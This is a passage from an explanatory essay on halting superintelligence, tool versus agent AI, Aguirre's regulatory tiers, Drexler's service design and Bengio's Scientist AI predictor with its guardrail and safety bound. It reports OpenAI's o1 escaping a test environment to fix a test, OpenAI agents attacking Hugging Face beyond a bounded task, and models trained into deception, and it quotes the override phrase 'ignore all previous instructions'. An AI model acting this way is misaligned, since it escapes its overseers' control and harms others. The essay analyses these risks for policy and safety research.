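Advocates of an eventual exit also doubt that any ban could last for centuries. If a ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 5% chance of lasting three. For an even chance of lasting 300 years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.23%. This argument applies Yampolskiy's reasoning about the perpetual safety machine to the ban, and it has the same weakness. It assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, but a ban might become more stable as people got used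 to it. Legal bans on slavery have lasted more than a century in many countries. But those bans can survive individual violations, whereas a single successful violation of a ban on superintelligence might kill everyone.

### Exit conditions compared

The proposals differ on what would end the prohibition and who would decide:

| Proposal | What would permit superintelligence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
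| Yampolskiy | Nothing | Nobody |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Nothing (only the pause on advanced AI ends) | Congress, if it repeals the law |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | Several years of successful alignment research, expert agreement and strong controls on misuse | The US and China, by consensus |
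| Aguirre | Enough scientific understanding and ability to govern it | Humanity as a whole |

Each condition addresses a different objection. Years of successful alignment research would largely satisfy Scher and colleagues, but Aguirre would still worry that an aligned superintelligence would end up making the decisions. A worldwide vote would address consent but would not make an unsafe system safe.

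If a pause lasts until there is scientific consensus on safety, its length depends heavily on how much agreement officials require. If they required 90% of experts to agree, a 15% minority who thought alignment was impossible could block superintelligence forever. If they required only a simple majority, companies that employed most of the experts might get the pause lifted quickly.

Governments could require several conditions at once. Suppose each of three independent tests passes an unsafe design 20% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time. An unsafe design would pass all three 0.8% of the time, but a safe one would pass all three only 51% of the time. In practice the tests would miss some of the same flaws, so an unsafe design would pass all three more often than this.

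Soares suggests avoiding most of this problem by working on human intelligence enhancement or whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) instead of building AGI from scratch. MIRI considers these approaches much less risky and their success easier to recognise. In 2000, Joy rejected the idea of copying people into machines because he doubted that the copies would still be human.

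### Year 30 of a halt

Suppose a halt that began in 2027 is still in force in 2057. For the past ten years, alignment researchers have correctly predicted how every permitted model would behave, but nobody has tested their methods on a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy would presumably keep the ban, because ten good years with weaker systems do not guarantee a perfect record with stronger ones. Ellen would want proof that people could contain the machinery's side effects indefinitely. Scher and colleagues would look for expert agreement and controls on misuse, and might then support a single, cautious international project. Soares and Yudkowsky would probably ask who had done the research. Both think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability, so they would trust the result more if it came from enhanced researchers. Aguirre would ask whether institutions were ready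 and want the whole world to take part in the decision.

If a thirty-year halt produced no progress, supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of a pause would both extend it, but they would spend the next thirty years differently. Someone who believes control is impossible has little reason to fund alignment research, and may fear that a plausible but false solution would end the ban. Supporters of a pause want the halt because it gives time for that research or for work on human enhancement.

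The choice would matter most if the halt collapsed. If the risk of collapse is 1% a year, the chance of it happening within thirty years is 26%, and enforcement would probably get harder with time. Even if restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress to 10% a year, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2027 would take about 6 × 10²² in 2057. Whoever broke the ban would have only the alignment methods that researchers had developed by then.

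## Narrow and tool AI in place of general agents

People could more easily sustain a long halt if they could get most of what they want from AI without superintelligent agents. They might get it from narrow AI, which is limited to one domain, or from tool AI, which extends what people do and stays under their direction. A system can be one without being the other. A driverless taxi is narrow but acts on its own, and a chatbot that never acts is a tool even if it can discuss any subject.

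### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it is strong in three properties at once:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks it had no specific training for, and can learn new ones.
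- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do this across a broad range of tasks.

OpenAI's definition of AGI, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That describes all three properties together. Aguirre would steer companies toward systems with one or two of them by making the rules stricter with each:

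| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
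| RT-4 | Above a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

On paper RT-3 permits AGI, but nobody can currently give the guarantee it requires, so in practice it works as a ban.

The caps start at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. About 100,000 H100 chips at full speed would reach the running cap, and would reach the training cap in about 116 days. The training cap is a thousand times the MIRI agreement's upper limit because Aguirre intends it only as a backstop against superintelligence and accepts that it probably would not prevent AGI. A fixed training cap also becomes less restrictive over time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a cap set in March 2025 would by the end of 2026 allow capabilities that required about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap was set.

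Liability would do more to deter AGI development. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible. Executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. Ordinary liability would apply to systems that were weak, narrow, passive, provably safe, or at least ten times below the caps. No court can award damages after human extinction, and Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks. But legislators could clarify liability quickly, while regulators were still writing rules.

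AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is expert at one task and does nothing on its own, so it belongs in RT-1. Waymo's driverless taxis act autonomously but only drive, which puts them in RT-1, or in RT-2 if regulators judge that they match skilled drivers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face probably belong in RT-3, because they were autonomous and general, and Aguirre already counted OpenAI's older o3 model as strong in intelligence. By these definitions, companies have passed the point where Aguirre wanted them to stop, so governments would now have to withdraw products or restrict what those products can do.

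RT-2 may also include few general models. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His definition of autonomy includes what someone could easily make a system do, so a strict regulator would move almost every expert-level general model into RT-3.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Aguirre would let developers combine limited components into a larger system that people can monitor. The engineer Eric Drexler had already worked out such a design, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task within set limits on its output, time and resource use.

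To design a bridge, for example, one service might survey the site, another propose designs, a third calculate loads and a fourth look for flaws. An engineer would then choose among the designs that passed these checks. If no existing service could model some unusual soil at the site, a service for developing services would build one that could. The collection could therefore learn to do any task without any single service being able to do them all. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" in the name serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

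Drexler did not expect development under Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) to be slow, because AI tools could speed it up by automating one part of AI research after another, without any system rewriting itself. CAIS promises superintelligent performance without halting AI development, and gives up only the single agent in charge. Drexler acknowledges that the same services would make it easier to build a dangerous agent. Pessimists would still want someone to prevent that, but CAIS gives no one the power to do so.

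In Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services. But general models that can each translate, write code and answer medical questions have largely replaced the many specialised systems Drexler envisioned. Often only an instruction confines such a model to one task, so its other abilities remain and could be unlocked, whereas a program that only learned to translate has no others.

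### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent would calculate the same route and then drive it. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out. Tricking the driver would then serve no purpose, because the program does not aim to get the driver to take the route.

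Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* argues that for hard problems the calculation itself is dangerous. Google Maps searches a known map, but a tool that looked for a cure for cancer would have to work out what its user wants, model the world, search among far more plans than it could check, and explain the result. Each step could go wrong. If the tool proposed a DNA sequence, nobody could tell by reading the sequence whether the resulting protein would work.

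Asking for clear explanations creates another problem, because the program must then choose its words by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient is certain to die, and the patient despairs and dies as a result, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

A defender of tools replied in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* that a tool would work out its answer separately from deciding how to present it. Drexler similarly proposes advisers that predict what would happen if a person followed each plan, but are not rewarded for getting a plan accepted. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, but they would still be unable to check the hardest answers. Drexler admits that competition may favour AI that tells people what they like to hear.

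*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses everything they own, the best plan may be to let the AI act, since it is their most capable resource. They can refuse, but then they have to settle for a worse plan.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tool AIs would lose out to agents even if the tools were safe, partly because waiting for human approval slows them down. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, including ten that a person spends approving the AI's proposals. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job still takes 10.9 minutes, while a competitor who removes the person finishes in 54 seconds. People can also make the results worse. Teams of people and chess programs once did well by having the people choose among the programs' suggestions, but from about 2007 these teams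 increasingly lost through human mistakes.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A medical trial that can stop early or change course often needs fewer patients than one with a fixed plan, and an AI that chooses its own data and experiments gains in the same way. Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

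The argument from speed is strong in trading or war, where a faster rival wins, but weaker where other steps take much longer than human review. In medicine, for example, a week of review adds little to years of clinical trials. The argument from learning proves less than it seems to. Gwern treats a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on as a kind of agency, but a translation program can make that choice with no power to act in the world. The short proof compares performance but not risk, which Aguirre's liability rules would make companies pay for.

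### General models as agents in 2026

The first large language models were closer to what Karnofsky expected. They became very general by predicting text people had already written, and they hardly acted. Then developers began training them with reinforcement learning on harder problems and connecting them to other software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. One example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test. The supplement also points out that companies build agents because customers want them.

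Whether a model is an agent now depends partly on what its users connect it to. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, distinguishes tools for observing from tools for acting, and narrow tools from general ones. A tool that runs any code expands what an agent can do far more than one that only transfers a cryptocurrency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. That helps a regulator who controls the finished product, but anyone with the model's weights can choose a different level of autonomy. Customers may also resist such limits, because close human oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth buying, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes.

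Drexler claims that people can easily disrupt collusion between AI systems if they take precautions such as giving the systems different knowledge and competing roles, and limiting their communication. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack even though OpenAI had given them only a bounded task. The attack shows that a bounded task is not a sufficient safeguard. It does not refute Drexler's whole design, because these agents could communicate freely enough to coordinate.

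Tools can do much of what agents do, but more slowly, and companies will keep turning them into agents unless a rule forbids it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal limits on how much agency a system may have, similar to emission standards. Regulators would first have to agree on how to measure agency, and a model's measured agency could change whenever someone connected it to new software.

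### Telling narrow from general

A rule that exempts narrow AI also needs a definition of "narrow", and existing law offers little help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only eight legal definitions of general-purpose AI, compared with 27 of generative AI. The EU sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and South Korea sets its at 10²⁶, so a model trained with an amount of compute between the two falls under only the EU's rule.

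Regulators could apply four tests:

| Test | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Inspectors can check it before training | A safe translator may need broad text, while a model for designing viruses needs only biology |
| Compute | Easy to measure | GPT-3 was general at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a narrow model could use more |
| Test scores | Measure abilities directly | No set of tests covers every task, and further training can add abilities |
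| Permitted use | Easy to write into a licence | The model keeps its other abilities, and a thief can ignore the licence |

Even a single use is hard to define. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. The model looks very general if its use is defined as "social media" but narrow if it is defined as "predicting the next word". The first definition would make ordinary encryption software more general than a language model.

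*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) recommends regulating uses and their effects, because compute is a poor proxy for most harms. This makes sense for discrimination in hiring, which happens only when an employer uses the system. Pessimists fear a system that could do harm before anyone sells it, and a rule about use would apply too late to prevent that.

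Two of the tests work better together. Inspectors could approve the training data in advance, then check the finished model on subjects outside its field. A protein model should do no better than guessing on questions about law or hacking. This standard would be strict enough for a halt, but it would exclude many useful systems that combine general and specialised training.

### A biology model built on a language model

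Google and Yale released C2S-Scale, a system of this kind, in October 2025. They started with Gemma 2, a general language model with 27 billion parameters, and trained it further on data about single cells. They wrote each cell as a "sentence" that listed its genes in order of activity. The model predicted that the drug silmitasertib would, under certain conditions, make tumours more visible to the immune system, and experiments on human cells confirmed the prediction.

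The model's purpose is narrow, but most of its training was general. Google trained Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. One pass through a billion tokens of cell data adds about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than 0.01%. Aguirre's accounting would add the two figures, and Wang and colleagues likewise treat a general model as general after specialised training. The MIRI agreement would forbid training a new base model of this size, though the extra biological training would be far below its limits.

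Training a model only on biological data would not settle whether it is narrow, either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts an AI as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of distinct tasks within structural biology alone. A narrow model is also not necessarily safe. Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. A regulator would do better to license C2S-Scale as a general but passive model, test it for dangerous biological knowledge, and restrict what people may connect it to.

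### What narrow systems have delivered

Narrow AI has done best where the data are measurements and anyone can check the answer. AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Aguirre, it used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is on the order of 10²⁰ FLOP, and a training run of that size would need no permission even under the MIRI agreement.

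Weather forecasting has not needed general AI either. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather data. In 2023 it beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It still relied on conventional systems for data on the current weather.

Driving is mostly a success for narrow AI. Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would expect from human drivers. But Aguirre notes that very reliable driving requires extensive knowledge of the real world, and Waymo has since used Google's general Gemini models to help its cars interpret rare situations. A strict ban on general components might therefore leave the existing taxis on the road but slow their spread to harder places.

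In drug discovery, narrow systems have found promising molecules. MIT researchers trained a network on about 2,300 molecules, and in 2020 it identified halicin, an antibiotic that then cleared infections in mice. Insilico Medicine used largely specialised AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial reported in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works. General models can help researchers read papers and plan experiments, but new drugs still have to be tested in patients, so narrow AI could probably deliver much of the near-term benefit.

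General models have the advantage over specialised ones in work that consists of language and reasoning. In 2023 Microsoft researchers used prompts alone to get GPT-4 to 90.2% on a set of US medical exam questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, had scored 86.5%. The same happened in mathematics. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems came within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit, and general models have since solved famous open problems. Alignment research also consists largely of reasoning, mathematics and code, so narrow AI would probably help least with alignment, the problem that a halt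 is meant to give people time to solve.

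## The Scientist AI design for a predictor without goals

General language models began as predictors of text, and companies have since trained them to act. Yoshua Bengio, one of the AI pioneers who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, wants to build a general AI that only predicts. People could ask it about any subject and it would answer with a probability, but it would have no goals of its own. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

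Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, called the design Scientist AI. It treats agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending messages or running code.
- Goal-directedness is the tendency to choose outputs for what they will bring about.
- Intelligence is the ability to understand and predict the world.

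Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in a later overview that the design pursues intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness. Limiting affordances is not enough, because a system that only prints numbers can still influence the people who read them, so most of the design work goes into preventing the system from having goals.

Bengio thinks unwanted goals enter today's models in two ways. Models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward the models for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both the data and the training.

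### Recording who said what

Before training, a process called contextualization would sort every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code, and proven statements would count as facts. Everything else would become a communication act, a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", instead of containing the claim alone.

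The predictor treats the truth of the claim as a latent variable, which it never observes but must estimate because it helps explain the data. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and papers are four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One paper raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent paper raises it to 94%. The source matters because a paper that copies the first doesn't raise the probability any further.

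The predictor would still learn about lies and ambitions, but as facts about the people who wrote the text. Nothing would lead it to continue the text in their voice.

### Training toward the Bayesian posterior

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves given some starting assumptions and all the data. For a statement *y* in a context *x*, it is

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

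where *D*ₙ is the set of *n* training records and *P*₀ is the prior, which spreads belief over possible causal models of the world and favours shorter ones. Nobody can calculate this exactly for so many statements, so a neural network, *Q*, learns to approximate it. The training loss *J* is zero only if *Q* matches *P*ₙ on every query.

Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the evidence and never on how listeners will react. It can still be wrong if the data are poor. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also argued that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single correct target. They contrast this with experiments in which larger training runs made current models more prone to deception.

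For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements. If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true, and the system averages over several explanations. People can read the steps as well as the final probability.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

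A predictor might still learn to make its own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and deliberately plays badly. Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive by keeping the data fixed during a training run and never rewarding, ranking or selecting a predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of an answer, as long as they do not reward it for producing those effects.

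Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The predictor outputs the probability of a step to the right, and any output between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore move the marker to position 5 while remaining perfectly accurate. Consequence-invariance prevents this by requiring mirror-image outputs. A predictor that outputs 70% at position −3 must output 30% at position 3, so it cannot push the marker right from both places. But it could still push the marker toward 0, because that goal is symmetric around 0.

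The protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, and the paper does not analyse this for realistic cases. The requirement also applies to the training process, and a finished predictor could still violate the symmetry through lopsided errors.

### One query, from data to guardrail

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, releases or withholds each answer. It uses the predictor as a guardrail to estimate how much the answer would increase the probability of a harm that the designers have specified. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase, measured in log-odds (ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*), reaches a threshold *α*.

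LawZero gives an example in which someone asks about making a poison:

1. The training data contain relevant measurements as facts and chemists' statements as claims.
2. A user enters a statement that carrying out steps X, Y and Z will yield five grams or more of a lethal toxin.
3. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that this is true.
4. The scaffold asks how likely serious harm would be if the user saw that number, and the predictor estimates 30%.
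5. The scaffold asks the same question for the case where the user gets no answer. LawZero gives no figure for this, so suppose it is 1%.
6. The log-odds of harm would rise from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. With a threshold of 0.1, the scaffold returns "noprediction".

A question about rain in Montreal would pass, since the answer hardly affects the chance of harm. LawZero expects familiar jailbreaks to work less well on this system than on a chatbot. If a user writes "ignore all previous instructions", the system records only that somebody wrote those words.

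A hundred answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09 would all pass the guardrail, but if their effects accumulated, they would multiply the odds of harm by about 8,100. Bengio and colleagues therefore also limit the total increase in log-odds over the whole deployment to *A*_safe. They have to assume that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would stay within this limit.

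### The safety bound

The guardrail fails if the predictor underestimates harm. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that training produces a predictor that does this badly enough to be dangerous:

*ν*ₜ(dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The left side is the probability that the predictor is dangerous after *t* training steps. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm, calculated with the exact posterior, by more than *A*_safe. The right side uses bands of predictors with nearly equal training loss. *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in a band.

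The theorem holds because the overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of the dangerous fractions in each band. After training, each fraction is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average is too. If *R*_shell were 10⁻¹² and *C*_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If *C*_bad were instead 10¹², the limit would be 100% and the theorem would give no useful bound.

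The argument therefore depends on the assumptions that make the two numbers small. One assumption is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The paper gives the example of a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, of predictors would make them all.

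Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But a neural network uses the same weights for every message, so one mistaken belief could cause all the errors. If 1% of predictors wrongly treated emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless, the dangerous fraction could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the training loss barely penalises the errors that matter.

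Another assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare at initialisation in every band, including the bands with low loss. This is hard to check because random networks almost never predict well, so ordinary sampling would produce hardly any networks from the bands where a useful predictor ends up. According to the paper, nobody can directly compute *R*_shell or *C*_bad in practice.

The last assumption is that training does not favour dangerous predictors. Consequence-invariance removes the direct reason for training to favour them, but an accidental one could remain. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data may itself be goal-seeking, because goal-seeking systems are more general than collections of simple rules. A commenter replies that developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations,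 not by trapping an agent in a box and asking it to predict. That describes how training works but does not settle what kind of model it finds. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden goal-seeker would still need a rare pattern of coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on the size of *R*_shell.

A weaker result holds even if training does not keep dangerous predictors rare. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior and becomes as safe as that posterior would be behind the guardrail. This result gives no protection during training, when a dangerous predictor might appear.

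### What the proof excludes

The bound covers only hidden goals that arise within the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, or data selected to steer the result.

The exclusion of honest mistakes matters most to pessimists who worry that a single error could be fatal. If nothing in the data suggests that a new experiment is dangerous, even the exact posterior may assign it a low probability of harm. Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI, that nobody can check a proposed DNA sequence by reading it, would still apply to a non-deceptive AI.

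### Whether anyone can separate claims from facts

The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Developers would probably need another AI to process so much text, and that AI could introduce its own errors. As a safeguard, the paper recommends treating a record as a claim when in doubt. Mistaking a fact for a claim only weakens the evidence, but the opposite mistake makes the predictor certain of something that may be false. Still, facts and claims are not easy to tell apart. Even the paper's example of a fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is a conclusion that people drew from many measurements.

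The predictor must also learn that "X is true" means more than "experts would say X". It would see few confirmed facts to learn this from outside science and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues reply that one underlying fact can explain many measurements and reports, so a predictor that looks for short explanations should find it. They present this as a premise to test, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent when someone paraphrases or translates a question. They also admit that the design only partly solves the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it has learned, because some of it may be impossible to put into words.

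### Turning the predictor into an agent

A short program could turn the predictor into an agent by listing a thousand plans, asking the predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carrying out the best one. Aguirre's rules might put a general, expert predictor in the most restricted legal tier because anyone could so easily make it autonomous. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum essay, adds that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might involve building an agent.

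Bengio replies that agency would then be in code that people can read, and that the guardrail would check each action. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a model's weights. But a search for effective plans tests the guardrail much harder than ordinary questions do. If the guardrail wrongly approves one plan in 100,000, a search through a million plans will turn up about ten wrongly approved plans, and some of them may look like the best available.

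The designers' definition of harm comes under the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that could withstand it would arguably solve alignment by itself. They say theirs need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is reasonable for a predictor with no goals, but less so once an agent is searching for loopholes. Anyone who stole the predictor could also remove the guardrail.

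### Predictions that change what they predict

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks a predictor how likely a start-up is to succeed, when investors will also see the answer. An announcement of 10% would be correct because investors would then hold back, and one of 90% would be correct because they would then invest. An announcement of 80% would also be correct, but that equilibrium is unstable. Since all three answers would be accurate, the predictor can't choose between them on accuracy alone, and the choice could become a way to influence the world.

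In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect. Heitzig objects that people do read the answer, so this describes the wrong world. The 2026 design instead looks for an answer *q* that remains correct after its release:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)).

The "do" means the predictor treats the release as an action and predicts its effects. If several answers qualify, the scaffold chooses by a published rule, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm.

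Heitzig would have the AI report a range set by a fixed rule, which leaves the AI no choice. The rule selects the smallest range that stays correct even if people act on only part of it. Suppose the start-up would have a 40% chance without any prediction, and announcing a range never moves the outcome further than announcing its individual values would. The rule then gives 10% to 40%, because someone who starts from 40% and keeps updating the forecast ends up at 10%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 10% to 90%. People must still choose between the two rules, and the wider range gives the founder little information.

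### Whether it can keep up with ordinary models

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects the design to fall behind because good science requires actively seeking information. It also argues that a system cannot learn causation from passive data alone. One commenter answers that an AI can use basic assumptions, such as causes coming before effects, and can learn from what people say about causes. The essay's author replies that such an AI would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

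Training data can include the results of experiments that people ran, which weakens the argument about causes. The scaffold can also search databases, and either people or the scaffold can run new experiments. The predictor can use the results in its next answer without being rewarded for its effects on the world.

Cost and performance are bigger worries. Bengio and colleagues would have to train a new language model on contextualized data, because they do not plan to start from an existing one. They argue that it should predict about as well as existing models trained with the same computing power, but they have not tested this. The design also rules out reinforcement learning that rewards effects on the world, and reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in general models. Canada and Germany have together promised LawZero up to $300 million, according to a release on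 PR Newswire, but customers would still prefer agents even if the predictor performed well.

### Experiments so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments on the predictor. The one experiment on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances, dropout, in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. The result is relevant to the danger of hidden goals, but does not show that Scientist AI would avoid them.

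Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. The search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many, but it would not prove the claim even if it found none. A first test that would take less compute is to retrain an existing language model on contextualized data and see whether it becomes more honest or reasons better.

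### A substitute for agents or a monitor for them

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using Scientist AI to speed up science, check the actions of agents, and help people build superintelligence more safely.

Used in place of agents, a Scientist AI could provide much of the scientific benefit of general AI, as long as people were willing to run the experiments and make the decisions themselves. It would also help with alignment research, where narrow AI is weakest. Using an honest predictor could avoid the circularity of trusting an unaligned agent to do that research, but only if people had good evidence that the predictor was honest.

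LawZero puts more emphasis on monitoring. Its research director, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems" in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with safety limits before installing the patch. Lu and Bengio would combine this with restricted permissions, independent checks and human approval, so that no single safeguard has to catch every problem.

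Using the predictor to monitor agents might have stopped some of those that attacked Hugging Face, but it offers a pessimist about alignment less than replacing agents with the predictor would. The agents would still exist, the safety bound would not cover them, and developers could choose to leave the monitor out. A superintelligent agent might also find harmful plans that the predictor failed to recognise.

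A halt would give Scientist AI more time but could also obstruct it. Under the MIRI agreement, research into a new general training method would probably need permission, as would any training run large enough to compete with current models. Inspectors would need evidence that the predictor was safe before granting the exemption for safe projects, but LawZero would need large training runs to produce some of that evidence.

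## Methods of raising human intelligence and how long they take

People could also use a halt to raise their own intelligence and then return to alignment with more capable researchers. The most ambitious target comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes genetic engineering of future children. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) proposes creating many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so they would have an IQ of 205. If ability followed a bell curve exactly, about one in 10¹² people would be born with that ability by chance. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so there has probably never been one.

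Benson-Tilsen aims for seven standard deviations above the mean because he thinks safe AGI depends on philosophical problems that people alive today could not solve in the few decades available. Six would add little, since about one person in a billion, or around eight people now living, should reach that level by chance. He stops at seven because larger changes to the process that creates people would add needless risk. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower target in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, where they say people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be enough. Both targets are guesses because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

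Test makers scale IQ tests using samples of a few thousand people, so the tests can't distinguish ability found in one person in a million from ability found in one in a trillion. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect measure of problem-solving ability, but good enough to work with. Wisdom and creativity are harder to measure and therefore harder to raise. He wants to enhance many people partly so that some of them will have those qualities by chance.

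### Why evolution may have left few free gains

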